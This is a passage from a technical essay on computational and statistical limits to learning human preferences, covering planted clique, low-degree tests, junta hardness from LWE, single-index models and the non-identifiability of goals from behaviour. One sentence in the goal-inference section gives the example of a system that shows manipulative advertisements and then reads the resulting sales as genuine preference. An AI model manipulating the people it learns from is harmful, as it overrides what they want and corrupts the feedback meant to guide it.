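Quentin Berthet and Philippe Rigollet showed in 2013 that this extra factor of $s$ is unavoidable if planted clique is hard. To turn a graph into a data set, their reduction splits the vertices into two halves. Each vertex in one half becomes a sample, and its $+1$ and $-1$ entries for the vertices in the other half become the features. The reduction then multiplies each sample by a random sign. Most samples are pure noise, but in a sample that comes from a clique member, the features that belong to the clique all have the same sign.

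These estimates ignore constants and logarithms. The clique supplies $s\approx k$ relevant features and an extra variance of $\theta\approx k^2/n$, so the fast methods need about $s^2/\theta^2\approx n^2/k^2$ samples. The graph provides about $n$, which is enough exactly when $k\ge\sqrt n$. A fast test that needed substantially fewer samples would therefore detect cliques smaller than $\sqrt n$. The reduction produces non-Gaussian data, so it applies only to tests that work for a somewhat broader class of distributions.

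### Why researchers believe the problem is hard

No one has proved that finding small planted cliques quickly is impossible. Such a proof would also show that P ≠ NP, since finding large cliques is an NP problem. The evidence that the problem is hard consists of failed attempts to find a fast algorithm, lower bounds for restricted families of algorithms, and reductions from planted clique to other problems that nobody can solve quickly.

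Mark Jerrum proved in 1992 that a natural random walk, which adds and removes vertices one at a time, fails to find the clique. Vitaly Feldman and colleagues later studied statistical query (SQ) algorithms. A single graph is not a set of independent samples, so they used a two-sided version of the problem in which each sample is one vertex's list of neighbours. They proved that if $k\le n^{1/2-\delta}$ for a constant $\delta>0$, SQ algorithms need more than polynomially many queries at the precision that $n$ samples allow.

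Sum-of-squares is a family of convex relaxations of search problems, in which level $d$ takes time $n^{O(d)}$ to solve. The evidence of hardness is slightly weaker for sum-of-squares, as Kunisky and Mao point out. The best bounds show that level $d$ fails for $k\le n^{1/2-c\sqrt{d/\log n}}$, where $c$ is a constant, so they don't cover values of $k$ just below $\sqrt n$.

Reductions such as Berthet and Rigollet's add a different kind of support for the conjecture. Researchers have also reduced planted clique, or variants of it, to community detection and other clustering problems. A fast enough algorithm for any of these problems would also solve the clique problem behind it, and nobody has found one. Cryptographers have started to rely on the conjecture too. *Using the Planted Clique Conjecture for Cryptography* (Ghosal, Hair and colleagues, 2026) builds a public-key encryption scheme on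 planted clique and a second assumption, about noisy linear equations. The planted clique assumption is that, for some constants $0<\alpha<1$ and $0<\delta<1/2$, no algorithm of size $n^{O(\log^{\alpha}n)}$ can tell a graph with a planted clique of $n^{\delta}$ vertices from a random one with an advantage above 1/3. Both constants could be as small as 0.001. The assumption requires more than polynomial hardness, but only for some clique size, which may be far below $\sqrt n$.

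### The low-degree test

The most widely used evidence of this kind comes from polynomials. Treat each possible edge as a variable and consider every polynomial $f$ of degree at most $D$ in these variables. Write $P$ for the planted distribution and $Q$ for the purely random one. The *low-degree advantage* is

$$\mathrm{Adv}_{\le D}(P,Q)=\max_{\deg f\le D}\frac{\left|\mathbb{E}_P f-\mathbb{E}_Q f\right|}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}_Q f}}.$$

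The advantage measures how far planting shifts the mean of the best polynomial of degree at most $D$, in units of that polynomial's standard deviation without planting. If the advantage stays bounded as $n$ grows, no such polynomial reliably separates the two distributions by this measure.

The simplest polynomial counts edges. In a random graph with a million vertices, the count has a standard deviation of about 354,000. A clique of 1,000 vertices adds about 250,000 edges, or 0.7 standard deviations, while a clique of 40 adds 390, or 0.001 standard deviations. Polynomials of higher degree can count triangles and other patterns, with each pair scored $+1$ or $-1$ as before. For a pattern with $v$ vertices, the ratio of the clique's effect to the standard deviation is proportional to $(k/\sqrt n)^v$. So if $k$ is much smaller than $\sqrt n$, larger patterns individually do even worse. Samuel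 Hopkins showed in 2018 that low-degree polynomials fail when $k$ is below about $\sqrt n$, even if they combine patterns.

Near $\sqrt n$, combining patterns does help, and the newest algorithms are based on it. Trees, for example, are connected patterns without loops. Allowing for symmetries, the number of trees grows by a factor of about $e$ with each extra vertex, while the squared ratio for each tree shrinks, being multiplied by $k^2/n$. The growth outweighs the shrinkage when $k>\sqrt{n/e}$, or about 607 in the example. In 2015, a message-passing algorithm by Yash Deshpande and Andrea Montanari could already find cliques down to this size in time close to $n^2$.

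Kunisky and Mao also count slightly more tangled patterns and find cliques as small as $0.332\sqrt n$, about 332 vertices in a million-vertex graph, in time $n^{2.37}$. Earlier methods needed $n^3$. At $0.076\sqrt n$, they lower the exponent from 5 to about 4.2. In the same million-vertex graph, that means finding a clique of 76 vertices in about $10^{25}$ steps instead of $10^{30}$, if these large-$n$ results hold at that size. As of September 2026, algorithms near $\sqrt n$ are still improving by constant factors in clique size, but the barrier below $\sqrt n$ has not moved.

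Low-degree bounds and SQ bounds mostly agree because both depend on how much two planted distributions resemble each other when their hidden structures are chosen independently. When the resemblance is weak, methods based on averages and methods based on low-degree polynomials both have difficulty detecting the hidden structure. Matthew Brennan and colleagues proved in 2021 that the two kinds of bound are nearly equivalent for many detection problems with independent samples, under conditions that include some tolerance of noise. A low-degree bound and an SQ bound for the same problem should therefore not count as independent evidence.

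### Where the low-degree test misleads

Hopkins proposed in 2018 that a bounded advantage implies hardness for all fast algorithms. The claim needed restrictions from the start, because noiseless linear equations modulo 2 have zero advantage even at a degree proportional to $n$, yet Gaussian elimination solves them. Lattice reduction, another algebraic method, beats low-degree polynomials on other noiseless problems.

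Hopkins therefore required that each variable be replaced by a coin toss with some fixed probability, that the null distribution be uniform, and that relabelling the vertices leave the planted distribution unchanged. Justin Holmgren and Alexander Wein found that without the last condition, error-correcting codes give counterexamples. Researchers applied the conjecture with these conditions to dozens of problems, and many used a more general version in which a bounded advantage at degree $D$ rules out any algorithm faster than about $n^D$, up to logarithmic factors in the exponent.

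The general version of the low-degree conjecture is false. *The Quasi-Polynomial Low-Degree Conjecture is False* (Buhai, Hsieh and colleagues, 2025) constructs random graphs that meet every condition of the conjecture and on which tests of degree up to almost $n$ have zero advantage. According to the conjecture, distinguishing these graphs from purely random ones should take nearly exponential time, but it takes only $n^{O(\log n)}$. The graphs encode values of a random polynomial over a finite field. Any small set of these values is perfectly random, so low-degree tests can't detect the difference, but a decoding algorithm can use many values together to recover the polynomial despite the noise.

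That still left open whether a bounded advantage rules out polynomial time, which was what most applications needed. Mao (2026) showed in *The Polynomial-Time Low-Degree Conjecture is False* that it does not. For any fixed $r\ge3$, Mao's graphs have zero advantage up to a degree of order $(\log n)^{r-1}$, yet a test identifies them in time $O(n^2)$, about the time it takes to read the graph.

Mao's test is a form of Gaussian elimination that tolerates noise. It picks a set of anchor vertices, with size proportional to $\log n$, and about $\sqrt n$ other vertices. For each of the others, it builds a column from entries recording which anchors the vertex is joined to and products of several of those entries. In a random graph, the columns are linearly independent modulo 2. In the planted graph, hidden algebraic structure confines the noiseless columns to a small space, so some of them must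 be linear combinations of others.

Noise would ruin a large system of equations, but each column here depends on few edges. With 40 anchors and 1% of the edges resampled, about two thirds of the columns are unaffected. These columns are numerous enough to remain linearly dependent, and the test works without identifying them.

The low-degree method's results are still theorems about low-degree polynomials, which capture many of the algorithms that people use but not all of the simple ones. Buhai and colleagues also built a pair of matrix distributions, with a non-uniform null, that polynomials of degree up to about $n^{1/3}$ cannot distinguish but that can be distinguished by their largest eigenvalues. Mao suggests that a corrected conjecture would have to exclude algebraic structure that an algorithm can still detect after noise is added, and nobody has yet found a natural condition that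 does so. Planted clique has no known structure of this kind, and none of the counterexamples leads to a faster algorithm for it. But a bounded advantage in a new problem, such as learning some class of human preferences, is weaker evidence of hardness than it seemed before 2025.

### Tradeoffs from worst-case hardness

The planted clique assumption is about typical graphs, and nobody knows how to derive it from P ≠ NP, which concerns the hardest cases. Blanc, Koch and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs from NP-hardness*, found a learning problem for which a worst-case assumption is enough to prove a gap between having enough data and having enough computing time. The result holds even for improper learners, which may output any efficient rule that predicts well.

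The class contains one rule $f_\varphi$ for each logical formula $\varphi$. Each input pairs a formula with a position $i$. If the formula in the input is $\varphi$, the label is bit $i$ of an encoded version of the first assignment that satisfies $\varphi$. For any other formula, the label is 0. If no assignment satisfies $\varphi$, the label is always 0.

A learner with unlimited computing time can reach error $\varepsilon$ from about $1/\varepsilon$ examples. Once it sees a label of 1, it can read $\varphi$ off the input, solve the formula by brute force and predict every label. If it never sees a 1, it can safely answer 0. A learner with little computing time can instead memorise the inputs labelled 1 and answer 0 elsewhere. This takes almost no time but needs about $n/\varepsilon$ examples.

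To show that little is possible in between, Blanc and colleagues turn a fast learner that uses $m$ examples into a solver for formulas:

1. Choose $m$ random positions for the formula $\varphi$. The correct labels are unknown, so go through all $2^m$ ways of filling them in.
2. For each way, run the learner and use its rule to predict the label at every position.
3. Decode the predicted string into an assignment. The encoding is an error-correcting code, so a small share of wrong predictions does no harm.
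4. Check whether the assignment satisfies $\varphi$.

If $\varphi$ has a solution, one of the guesses is right and the learner's output will probably give a satisfying assignment. If $\varphi$ has no solution, the check always fails. A learner that needs 20 examples has to run about a million times, which is feasible, but one that needs 1,000 would have to run $2^{1000}$ times. So the argument rules out fast learners only if they use few examples. This restriction also lets the proof avoid a known obstacle to deriving hardness of learning from NP-hardness.

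The class was constructed for the proof, and a rater's goal is unlikely to resemble it. Still, the class shows that worst-case hardness alone can make extra examples necessary.

### Which of the assumptions still stand

The size of the gap depends on the hardness assumption. The safest version assumes NP ≠ RP, meaning that randomised polynomial-time algorithms cannot solve every NP problem, even if they may sometimes miss a solution that exists. The paper's introduction uses P ≠ NP, but the formal result needs the slightly stronger NP ≠ RP. Under this assumption, which has not been refuted, no polynomial-time learner can reach a certain constant error with $O(\log n)$ examples, although a constant number is enough without a time limit.

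A sharper version assumed the exponential time hypothesis for randomised algorithms. It concluded that, for some constant $\delta>0$, a learner with at most $\delta n$ examples needs more than $2^{\delta n}$ time. The October 2026 refutation covers the randomised form too, since a deterministic algorithm is a special case of a randomised one. The conclusion is also false for this class, because the slow learner can now use the new algorithm instead of brute force and finish in $2^{o(n)}$ time with a constant number of examples.

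The most ambitious version was meant to show gaps of any polynomial size $p(n)$, such as a constant number of examples versus $n^{100}$. It assumed that some problem whose solutions take $p(n)$ steps to check needs $2^{\Omega(p(n))}$ time to solve, even with randomness. Carmen Strassle, one of the paper's four authors, and Subercaseaux have since refuted this assumption too. Their paper, *Simulating Nondeterministic Turing Machines in Subexponential Deterministic Time* (2026), proves that time $2^{O(p/\sqrt{\log p})}$ always suffices.

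An older assumption is enough to recover much of the sharper result. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, propose returning to the Satisfiability Hypothesis, which Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt stated in 1990. Under this hypothesis, no algorithm decides the satisfiability of formulas of length $n$ in time $O(2^{n^{1-\varepsilon}})$ for any constant $\varepsilon>0$. The new algorithms are not fast enough to contradict it. The randomised form of the hypothesis, combined with the guessing argument above, implies that a learner with $n^{1-\varepsilon}$ examples needs more than $2^{n^{1-\varepsilon}}$ time. The gap would then still run from a constant number of examples to almost $n$.

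## Rules that depend on a few features among many

A parity of a few features is an example of a *junta*, a function of many variables that depends on only a few of them, in any way. If raters approve of exactly those answers that are accurate and on topic, their rule is a junta of two features, however many other features the answers have. A *decision tree* tests one feature at a time, uses each result to choose the next feature to test, and ends at a leaf, which gives a label. Any junta of $\kappa$ features can be written as a decision tree with at most $2^\kappa$ leaves, since the tree can test all $\kappa$ features.

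The obvious way to learn a junta is to try every set of $\kappa$ features among the $N$. For each set, the learner checks whether any two examples agree on all $\kappa$ features but have different labels. If no such pair exists, it records the observed labels in a table with $2^\kappa$ entries and uses the table to predict. This takes $N^{O(\kappa)}$ steps and works for any distribution of inputs. In 1989, Andrzej Ehrenfeucht and David Haussler found an algorithm that learns decision trees with $s$ leaves in $N^{O(\log s)}$ steps, so learning a tree with $2^\kappa$ leaves takes about as many steps as learning a junta of $\kappa$ features.

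The number of labels needed is small compared with the amount of search. For 10 relevant features among 1,000, the noiseless bound gives about 77,000 labels for 1% error and 99% confidence, while the search may have to go through $2.6\times10^{23}$ sets of features. More than nine tenths of the labels are needed to fill in the 1,024 table entries, and the rest to identify the features.

A prior that supplies a shortlist of features helps here as it does with parity, and an incomplete shortlist does less harm for most juntas than for parities. On uniformly random inputs, leaving out a feature that changes the verdict on 2% of answers adds only 1 percentage point to the error, compared with 50 for any relevant feature of a parity.

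### A lower bound from encryption

The statistical query (SQ) bound for parity implies that methods based on averages cannot learn some juntas quickly. It does not rule out other algorithms, such as Gaussian elimination, which solves noiseless parity in a second. *Hardness of Learning Juntas and Decision Trees from Subexponential LWE* (Vardi, November 2026) proves a conditional lower bound that covers all types of algorithm.

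The condition concerns *learning with errors* (LWE), a problem that much of modern cryptography relies on. It resembles noisy parity with a larger modulus. A secret vector $s$ has $n$ entries, each an integer modulo $q$. Each sample is a random vector $a$ together with the number $\langle a,s\rangle+e$ modulo $q$, where $e$ is a small random error. The task is to distinguish these samples from pairs in which both the vector and the number are random. Vardi sets $q=n^2$, draws errors with a spread proportional to $\sqrt n$, and allows about $2n\log_2 n$ samples.

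Vardi uses two versions of the assumption that LWE is hard. In the weaker version, there is some constant $\beta$ between 1/2 and 1 for which no algorithm running in time $2^{O(n^\beta)}$ can make the distinction with an advantage above 1/10. It follows that no polynomial-time algorithm learns juntas with

$$\kappa(N)=\Omega\!\left((\log N)^{\frac1\beta-1}(\log\log N)^2\right)$$

relevant features. For $\beta=2/3$, this threshold is $\sqrt{\log N}\,(\log\log N)^2$. The stronger version rules out every algorithm that runs in time $2^{o(n)}$, meaning that the exponent grows more slowly than $n$. Under this version, juntas are hard to learn as soon as $\kappa$ grows faster than $\log\log N\cdot\log\log\log N$.

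Both thresholds grow more slowly than $\log N$. A junta of $\log N$ features has a table with only $N$ entries, so a rule that depends on fewer features is short enough to write down, and the difficulty must lie in finding it.

The stronger assumption also gives a bound on running time. For $\kappa$ up to the order of $\log N$, it rules out learning in time

$$N^{o\left(\kappa/(\log\kappa\,\log\log N)\right)},$$

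compared with the $N^{O(\kappa)}$ of plain search. For $\log N$ relevant features, the exponents differ by a factor of only $(\log\log N)^2$. All these bounds apply to decision trees with $2^\kappa$ leaves as well. They hold even for improper learners, and even for learners that only need to beat a coin toss by an inverse-polynomial margin.

The proof turns a fast learner into a code breaker by training it on messages encrypted with a public key, as Klivans and Sherstov's proof did. In an encryption scheme that Oded Regev introduced along with LWE, the public key is a collection of LWE samples. To encrypt a bit, the sender adds up a random selection of the samples and, if the bit is 1, also adds about $q/2$ to the resulting number. Someone who knows $s$ can subtract the part of the number that comes from $s$. Because the errors are small, the result is close to 0 if the bit is 0 and close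 to $q/2$ if it is 1.

Decryption uses every entry of the encrypted message, so it is not yet a junta with few relevant features. Vardi therefore splits the message into blocks and replaces each block with a table listing what the block would contribute for every possible value of the matching part of the secret. Decryption reads one entry from each table, and the secret determines which. For example, with $n=10$ and $q=100$, blocks of two numbers give five tables of 10,000 entries each, and decryption reads five of the 50,000 entries. Larger blocks reduce the number of relevant entries and greatly increase the number of irrelevant ones.

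To attack LWE with a junta learner, one treats the given samples as a public key, trains the learner on encryptions made with that key, and tests it on new encryptions. If the samples are genuine, the learner predicts the encrypted bits. If they are random, the encryptions contain almost no information about the bits, so no learner can do noticeably better than guessing.

The theorem allows any distribution of inputs, which severely limits its bearing on human feedback. A single distribution on which learners fail is enough to prove such a bound, and the inputs in this one are enormous tables computed from encrypted messages. Vardi leaves open whether the result extends to uniformly random inputs. Elchanan Mossel, Ryan O'Donnell and Rocco Servedio had already improved on plain search for such inputs in 2003, with an algorithm that takes about $N^{0.7\kappa}$ steps if the labels are correct.

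The bounds also describe only what happens as $N$ grows. For a million features, ignoring hidden constants, $\log N$ is about 20 but the threshold for $\beta=2/3$ is about 83. For juntas of 20 features, the running-time bound has an exponent of about 1, compared with 20 for plain search, so it rules out almost nothing.

Still, the theorem covers some rules that look ordinary. One such rule accepts an answer if it passes every item on a checklist, where each item requires at least one of up to $\kappa$ features. The earlier method, which lists all possible conditions and strikes out the violated ones, can learn this rule, but its initial list has about $N^\kappa$ entries. Vardi's bounds apply to checklists with up to $2^\kappa$ items, so under the stronger assumption no method can avoid an exponent of $N$ that grows almost in proportion to $\kappa$.

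### The status of LWE

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published a quantum algorithm for problems closely related to LWE. These problems concern lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Solving LWE amounts to finding the grid point nearest to a given point. *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (Otto, 2026) reports that Anthropic used unreleased Claude models to find the algorithm and shared drafts with cryptographers and the US government two weeks before publishing it.

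Many practical encryption schemes use *structured* lattices, whose extra algebraic properties make the schemes more efficient. *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026) explains that the best practical attacks ignore these properties. Anthropic's algorithm uses them and, for lattices built from a fixed number of structured components of size $n$, takes time $n^{O(\log n)}$, which is far less than exponential.

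Encryption in current use is safe from this algorithm. CIRG, a newly formed panel of cryptographers, estimates in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that breaking even the smallest standard versions would take far more than $2^{1000}$ quantum operations. Vardi's assumptions are also safe, because they concern only classical algorithms for unstructured LWE, in which the vectors $a$ are independent and uniformly random. Anthropic reported no better attack on unstructured lattices, quantum or classical, and other results in the same release strengthen the theory behind them. CIRG considers this meaningful evidence that unstructured schemes are secure.

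Two papers from the autumn of 2026 come closer to Vardi's assumptions. *Provably Subexponential Algorithms for Bounded-Error LWE with Few Samples* (Lin and Vasudevan, 2026) solves unstructured LWE on a classical computer in time $2^{O(n/\ln\ln n)}$, using only slightly more than $n$ samples. An algorithm this fast for Vardi's parameters would refute the stronger assumption, since $n/\ln\ln n$ grows more slowly than $n$. But the method cancels unknowns by adding equations together, which also adds their errors, so it needs errors smaller than any fixed power of $n$, and Vardi's are of order $\sqrt n$. *A Provable Subexponential-Time Algorithm for LWE from n+o(n) Samples* (Hu, 2026, working with Xuyuan Han and Yiming Gao) achieves a similar running time and can handle errors as large as a power of $n$, but only if the modulus grows faster than any power of $n$, and Vardi's modulus is $n^2$.

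The refutation of the exponential time hypothesis has led to attacks on LWE too. *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors* (Smart, 2026) gives a subexponential-time attack for binary secrets if the logarithm of the error size grows more slowly than $\sqrt{\log n}$. ChatGPT wrote the derivation at Smart's prompting. Errors of order $\sqrt n$ are again too large for the attack.

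Vardi's weaker assumption is less vulnerable to improved algorithms. Even if the $2^{O(n/\ln\ln n)}$ algorithms were extended to errors of order $\sqrt n$, they would be too slow to contradict it, because $n/\ln\ln n$ grows faster than $n^\beta$ for every $\beta<1$. Under it, juntas would still be hard to learn, with the higher of the two thresholds.

### One hidden direction among many

A rule can also depend on a weighted combination of many features. Suppose a list $x$ of $d$ numbers, drawn independently from the standard normal distribution, describes each answer, and the score depends only on $z=w\cdot x$, where $w$ is an unknown vector of length 1. *Computational-Statistical Gaps in Gaussian Single-Index Models* (Damian, Pillaud-Vivien and colleagues, 2024) analyses how many samples it takes to find $w$. About $d$ samples are enough if computing time is unlimited.

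The difficulty for fast algorithms depends on the curve that relates $z$ to the score. If the score always rises with $z$, simple algorithms also succeed with about $d$ samples. Curves that go up and down can be much harder. To measure this, Damian and colleagues use the Hermite polynomials

$$h_1=z,\quad h_2=\frac{z^2-1}{\sqrt2},\quad h_3=\frac{z^3-3z}{\sqrt6},\quad h_4=\frac{z^4-6z^2+3}{\sqrt{24}},\ \dots$$

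which are uncorrelated with one another when $z$ is normal, just as different parities are on random inputs. The *information exponent* $k$ is the smallest $k\ge1$ for which the score $y$ is correlated with $h_k$, that is, $\mathbb E[y\,h_k(z)]\ne0$. A score with a linear trend has $k=1$. A U-shaped score such as $z^2$ has $k=2$, and the score $h_4(z)$ has $k=4$.

*Online stochastic gradient descent on non-convex losses from high-dimensional inference* (Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath, 2020) introduced this exponent to analyse gradient descent that uses each example only once. A random starting direction has an overlap with $w$ of about $1/\sqrt d$, or 0.03 for $d=1{,}000$. The gradient's pull towards $w$ is proportional to the overlap raised to the power $k-1$. For $k=4$ and $d=1{,}000$, the pull starts at about 1/30,000 of its possible strength, and random variation between examples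 almost hides it. Leaving this starting region takes about $d^{k-1}$ samples. The error then falls quickly, so almost all the data are used while there is little visible progress, as in the networks that learned small parities.

A broader family of methods can measure the correlation $\mathbb E[y\,g(x)]$ between the score and any function $g$ of the input. These *correlational queries* include the gradient of the squared error, because the score enters that gradient only through such products. The best of these methods need about $d^{k/2}$ samples. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the sample requirements compare as follows.

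| Method | Samples | With $d=1{,}000$ and $k=4$ |
|---|---|---|
| Online gradient descent | $d^{k-1}$ | 1,000,000,000 |
| Best correlational queries | $d^{k/2}$ | 1,000,000 |
| Unlimited computing time | $d$ | 1,000 |

### Transforming and reusing labels

Much of this gap comes from using the labels poorly. The score $h_4(z)$ exceeds 0.62 only if $z$ is above 2.45 or below −2.45, which happens for about 1.4% of examples. Among those examples, the variance along $w$ is about 7.8, compared with 1 in every perpendicular direction. A thousand of them are enough for ordinary principal component analysis to approximate $w$ well. Collecting that many takes about 70,000 labels, and the method needs no computationally intensive search.

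This method replaces each score with a yes-or-no label for whether the score exceeds 0.62, and the new label has an information exponent of 2. The *generative exponent* $k^\star$ is the lowest information exponent that any transformation of the label can produce. Damian and colleagues prove that efficient SQ algorithms need about $d^{k^\star/2}$ samples if $k^\star$ is at least 2, and they give a polynomial-time algorithm that uses about that many. If the score is a polynomial in $z$, as $h_4$ is, $k^\star$ is at most 2, and the number of samples needed is proportional to $d$.

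Gradient descent can use this without anyone choosing a transformation. When a network trains on the same example twice, the first step moves the weights by an amount that depends on $y$. The second gradient multiplies $y$ by a function of those shifted weights, which produces terms in $y^2$ and higher powers. Online gradient descent uses each example only once, so it never obtains these terms. *Neural network learns low-dimensional polynomials with SGD near the information-theoretic limit* (Lee, Oko and colleagues, 2024) shows that a two-layer network trained on reused batches learns any polynomial score from about $d$ samples, up to logarithmic factors.

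Some curves remain hard. The score $z^2e^{-z^2}$ has a generative exponent of 4, so efficient SQ algorithms need about a million samples for $d=1{,}000$, and Damian and colleagues construct smooth curves with arbitrarily high exponents. They also prove a matching bound for low-degree polynomials, but the counterexamples of 2025 and 2026 weaken this bound as evidence about algorithms in general. When labels have no noise, lattice methods beat the SQ bound on certain periodic curves.

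Transformations also don't help with yes-or-no labels, such as approvals and choices between two answers, which make up much of human feedback. Any function of a two-valued label only shifts and rescales it, so the two exponents are equal.

However, high exponents require exact cancellations, which real criteria are unlikely to produce. Suppose raters approve of an answer whenever $|z|$ is between 0.5 and about 1.61. These limits are balanced so that approval is uncorrelated with $h_1$, $h_2$ and $h_3$, and the exponent is 4. If the upper limit is 2 instead, approval has a correlation of about 0.19 with $h_2$. The exponent falls to 2, and the number of labels needed is on the order of $d/0.19^2$, or roughly 27,000.

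### Rules that contain simpler rules

The main objection to a pessimistic reading of all these bounds is that the hard targets contain nothing simpler to learn first. With features that are $+1$ or $-1$, compare

$$x_1x_2x_3x_4\qquad\text{and}\qquad x_1+x_1x_2+x_1x_2x_3+x_1x_2x_3x_4.$$

Both rules depend on the same four features. The first is a parity, so no smaller group of these features is correlated with the label. The second is a *staircase function*. The only single feature correlated with its label is $x_1$, so a learner can find it by checking each feature separately. The learner can then look for a feature whose product with $x_1$ is correlated with the label, which reveals $x_2$, and continue in the same way. With 1,000 features, this takes fewer than 4,000 checks, whereas searching for the parity means choosing among 41 billion sets of four.

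Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz showed in 2022 that wide two-layer networks can learn such staircases from a number of samples proportional to $d$, under some technical conditions. The following year they defined the *leap* of a function. The function is written as a sum of products of features, and the products are added one at a time. The leap is the largest number of new features that any one product adds, when the products are ordered to keep that number as small as possible. The staircase has a leap of 1 and the parity of four features has a leap of 4. They conjectured that online gradient descent takes time of about $d^{\max(\text{leap},\,2)}$, and proved a version of this for normally distributed inputs under additional assumptions. With $d=1{,}000$, that would be about a million steps for the staircase and a trillion for the parity.

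Rules with exceptions often have a small leap. Suppose raters prefer short answers, except when the question is technical *and* the user is an expert, in which case they prefer long ones. Let $x_1$ be $+1$ for a short answer, and let $x_2$ and $x_3$ be $-1$ for a technical question and an expert user. The verdict is then

$$\tfrac12\left(x_1+x_1x_2+x_1x_3-x_1x_2x_3\right),$$

which has a leap of 1. The default preference shows up in the labels by itself, and each condition shows up once the learner knows the default. By contrast, if a single condition reverses the preference in exactly half of all cases, the default cancels out and the verdict is a parity of two features. A slight general preference for short answers would be enough to bring the leap back to 1, though a very slight one takes many labels to detect.

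Whether human criteria generally have this form is an open empirical question. The theorems assume independent features with known distributions, and neither assumption holds for people's judgements. Most criteria plausibly consist of defaults and exceptions, because people also have to learn and apply them. The success of reward models trained on modest amounts of feedback is only weak evidence for this view, because pretraining could also explain that success.

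The leap also depends on which features the learner starts with. "Confident when the evidence is strong, hedged when it is weak" is a parity of two features, but for a learner that already has a feature for whether confidence matches evidence, it is a single feature with a leap of 1. A pretrained network may therefore easily learn a criterion that would be hard for a network trained from scratch.

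Rare exceptions take many labels to learn, even with a perfect staircase. Suppose a learner knows the default, and an unknown feature reverses the verdict but occurs in only one answer in a thousand. Until raters label an answer with that feature, every label follows the default, and the learner has no evidence that an exception exists. Raters have to label about 4,600 randomly chosen answers for a 99% chance of including at least one with the feature, however easy the computation is.

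## Two goals that fit the same human behaviour

A learner with enough labels and unlimited computing time could find any of the rules discussed so far. Even such a learner may be unable to identify a person's goal, because several incompatible goals can fit everything the person ever does.

*Inverse reinforcement learning* means working out what people want from what they do. Paul Christiano's *The easy goal inference problem is still hard* describes a version of this task with all the practical obstacles removed. The learner has unlimited computing time and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations, and it only has to find a reasonable approximation to what the person wants. Christiano considered even this version wide open. The table is enough to imitate the person, mistakes included. But to do better than the person, an AI needs to know which actions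 were mistakes, and the table does not show this.

### Planners and rewards

Mindermann and Armstrong (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, made this difficulty precise. A policy $\pi$ gives the action a person takes in each situation. A reward function $R$ gives every action in every situation a value between $-1$ and $1$. A *planner* $p$ is a function that turns any reward function into a policy, and it contains all of the person's reasoning ability and biases. A planner-reward pair fits the person if

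$$p(R)=\pi.$$

Every reward function is part of some pair that fits, because one possible planner ignores the reward and always produces $\pi$.

Suppose Ana is buying rice, oil and coffee, choosing between two packets of each that are equal in quality. She wants to pay as little per gram as possible. The two packets of rice are the same size, as are the two packets of oil, and she buys the cheaper one of each. The coffee packets differ in size. She takes the bigger one because she assumes it is better value, but it costs more per gram. Here are five pairs that fit her three choices.

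| Account of Ana | What she wants | How she chooses | Her mistakes | What an assistant serving that goal would buy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | Low prices per gram | Picks the best, but assumes bigger packets are cheaper | Coffee | Cheap rice, cheap oil, cheap coffee |
| Fully rational | Exactly what she bought | Picks the best | None | Cheap rice, cheap oil, dear coffee |
| Fully anti-rational | Anything except what she bought | Picks the worst | All three | Dear rice, dear oil, cheap coffee |
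| Indifferent | Nothing | Follows a fixed shopping list | None | Anything |
| True, with both parts reversed | High prices per gram | Does the opposite of what the true planner would do for that goal | Rice and oil | Dear rice, dear oil, dear coffee |

All five predict her shopping perfectly. If she has a preference in each choice, all eight possible combinations of preferences fit what she buys. Learning that she made exactly one mistake would still leave three combinations. Watching her for another year would not help either. If she always buys the bigger packet of coffee, "she likes low prices, and big packets of coffee" will fit as well as the truth.

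An assistant that knows only Ana's behaviour can do little to limit the damage. Mindermann and Armstrong apply a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues about *regret*, the reward lost compared with the best policy. For any policy the assistant follows, some reward function makes its regret at least half the largest possible regret. If Ana's three purchases matter equally, an assistant that tosses a coin for each gets 1.5 of them wrong on average, whatever she wants. No assistant can guarantee a better average.

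The problem is worse for systems that influence the people they learn from. Mindermann and Armstrong give the example of a system that shows manipulative advertisements and concludes from the sales that people really like the product. But the advertisements could have produced the same sales by overriding what people wanted.

### Whether simplicity helps

The fully anti-rational account looks absurd, and a natural remedy is to prefer simpler accounts. Mindermann and Armstrong measure the complexity $K$ of a pair by the length of the shortest program that produces it. They then show that the degenerate pairs (fully rational, fully anti-rational and indifferent) are about as simple as any pair that fits:

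1. Start with any pair that fits, such as the true one, and apply its planner to its reward. The result is the policy $\pi$.
2. For the indifferent pair, combine a planner that always produces $\pi$ with a reward of zero everywhere.
3. For the fully rational pair, give a reward of 1 to each action in $\pi$ and 0 to every other action. Combine this with a planner that picks the action with the highest immediate reward.
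4. For the fully anti-rational pair, reverse both parts of the fully rational one.

Each of these steps takes only a short piece of code. If the extra code is never longer than $c$ bits, then

$$K(\text{degenerate pair})\le K(\text{true pair})+c.$$

Reversing both parts of the true pair also changes its complexity by at most $c$, so simplicity barely distinguishes what a person wants from the opposite. Designing a programming language in which the true pair has a one-symbol name requires already knowing that pair. Accounting for running time does not help, since the indifferent pair runs about as fast as the policy.

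The inequality still allows the true pair to be the simplest. If each extra bit of complexity halves a pair's prior weight, a true pair only 20 bits simpler than a rival is about a million times as likely. Mindermann and Armstrong therefore need a further claim to conclude that a preference for simplicity leads to the wrong pair. They conjecture that the true pair is considerably more complex than the simplest pairs that fit the behaviour.

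One of their arguments is that the true pair must specify the size of every bias in every situation. In anchoring experiments, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. The argument is weak on its own because such biases affect behaviour, so any description of the policy must include them too. If brains worked by planning towards a stored reward, the shortest program for a person's behaviour might well contain the true pair.

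Their evidence about disagreement is more convincing. Joan Miller found systematic differences in how Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour. Even the order of questions can change how people describe their own values. A pair of planner and reward that determines what counts as a mistake therefore seems to contain information that the behaviour lacks. Christiano adds that human decisions come from many interacting processes shaped by evolution, so they may not divide cleanly into the two. The conjecture is plausible, but nobody has proved it, and a formal definition of the "reasonable" pair would nearly solve the problem.

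Whether or not the conjecture is true, the data cannot correct a wrong choice. Two pairs that fit the policy perfectly give every observation the same probability, so Bayes' rule leaves their odds unchanged:

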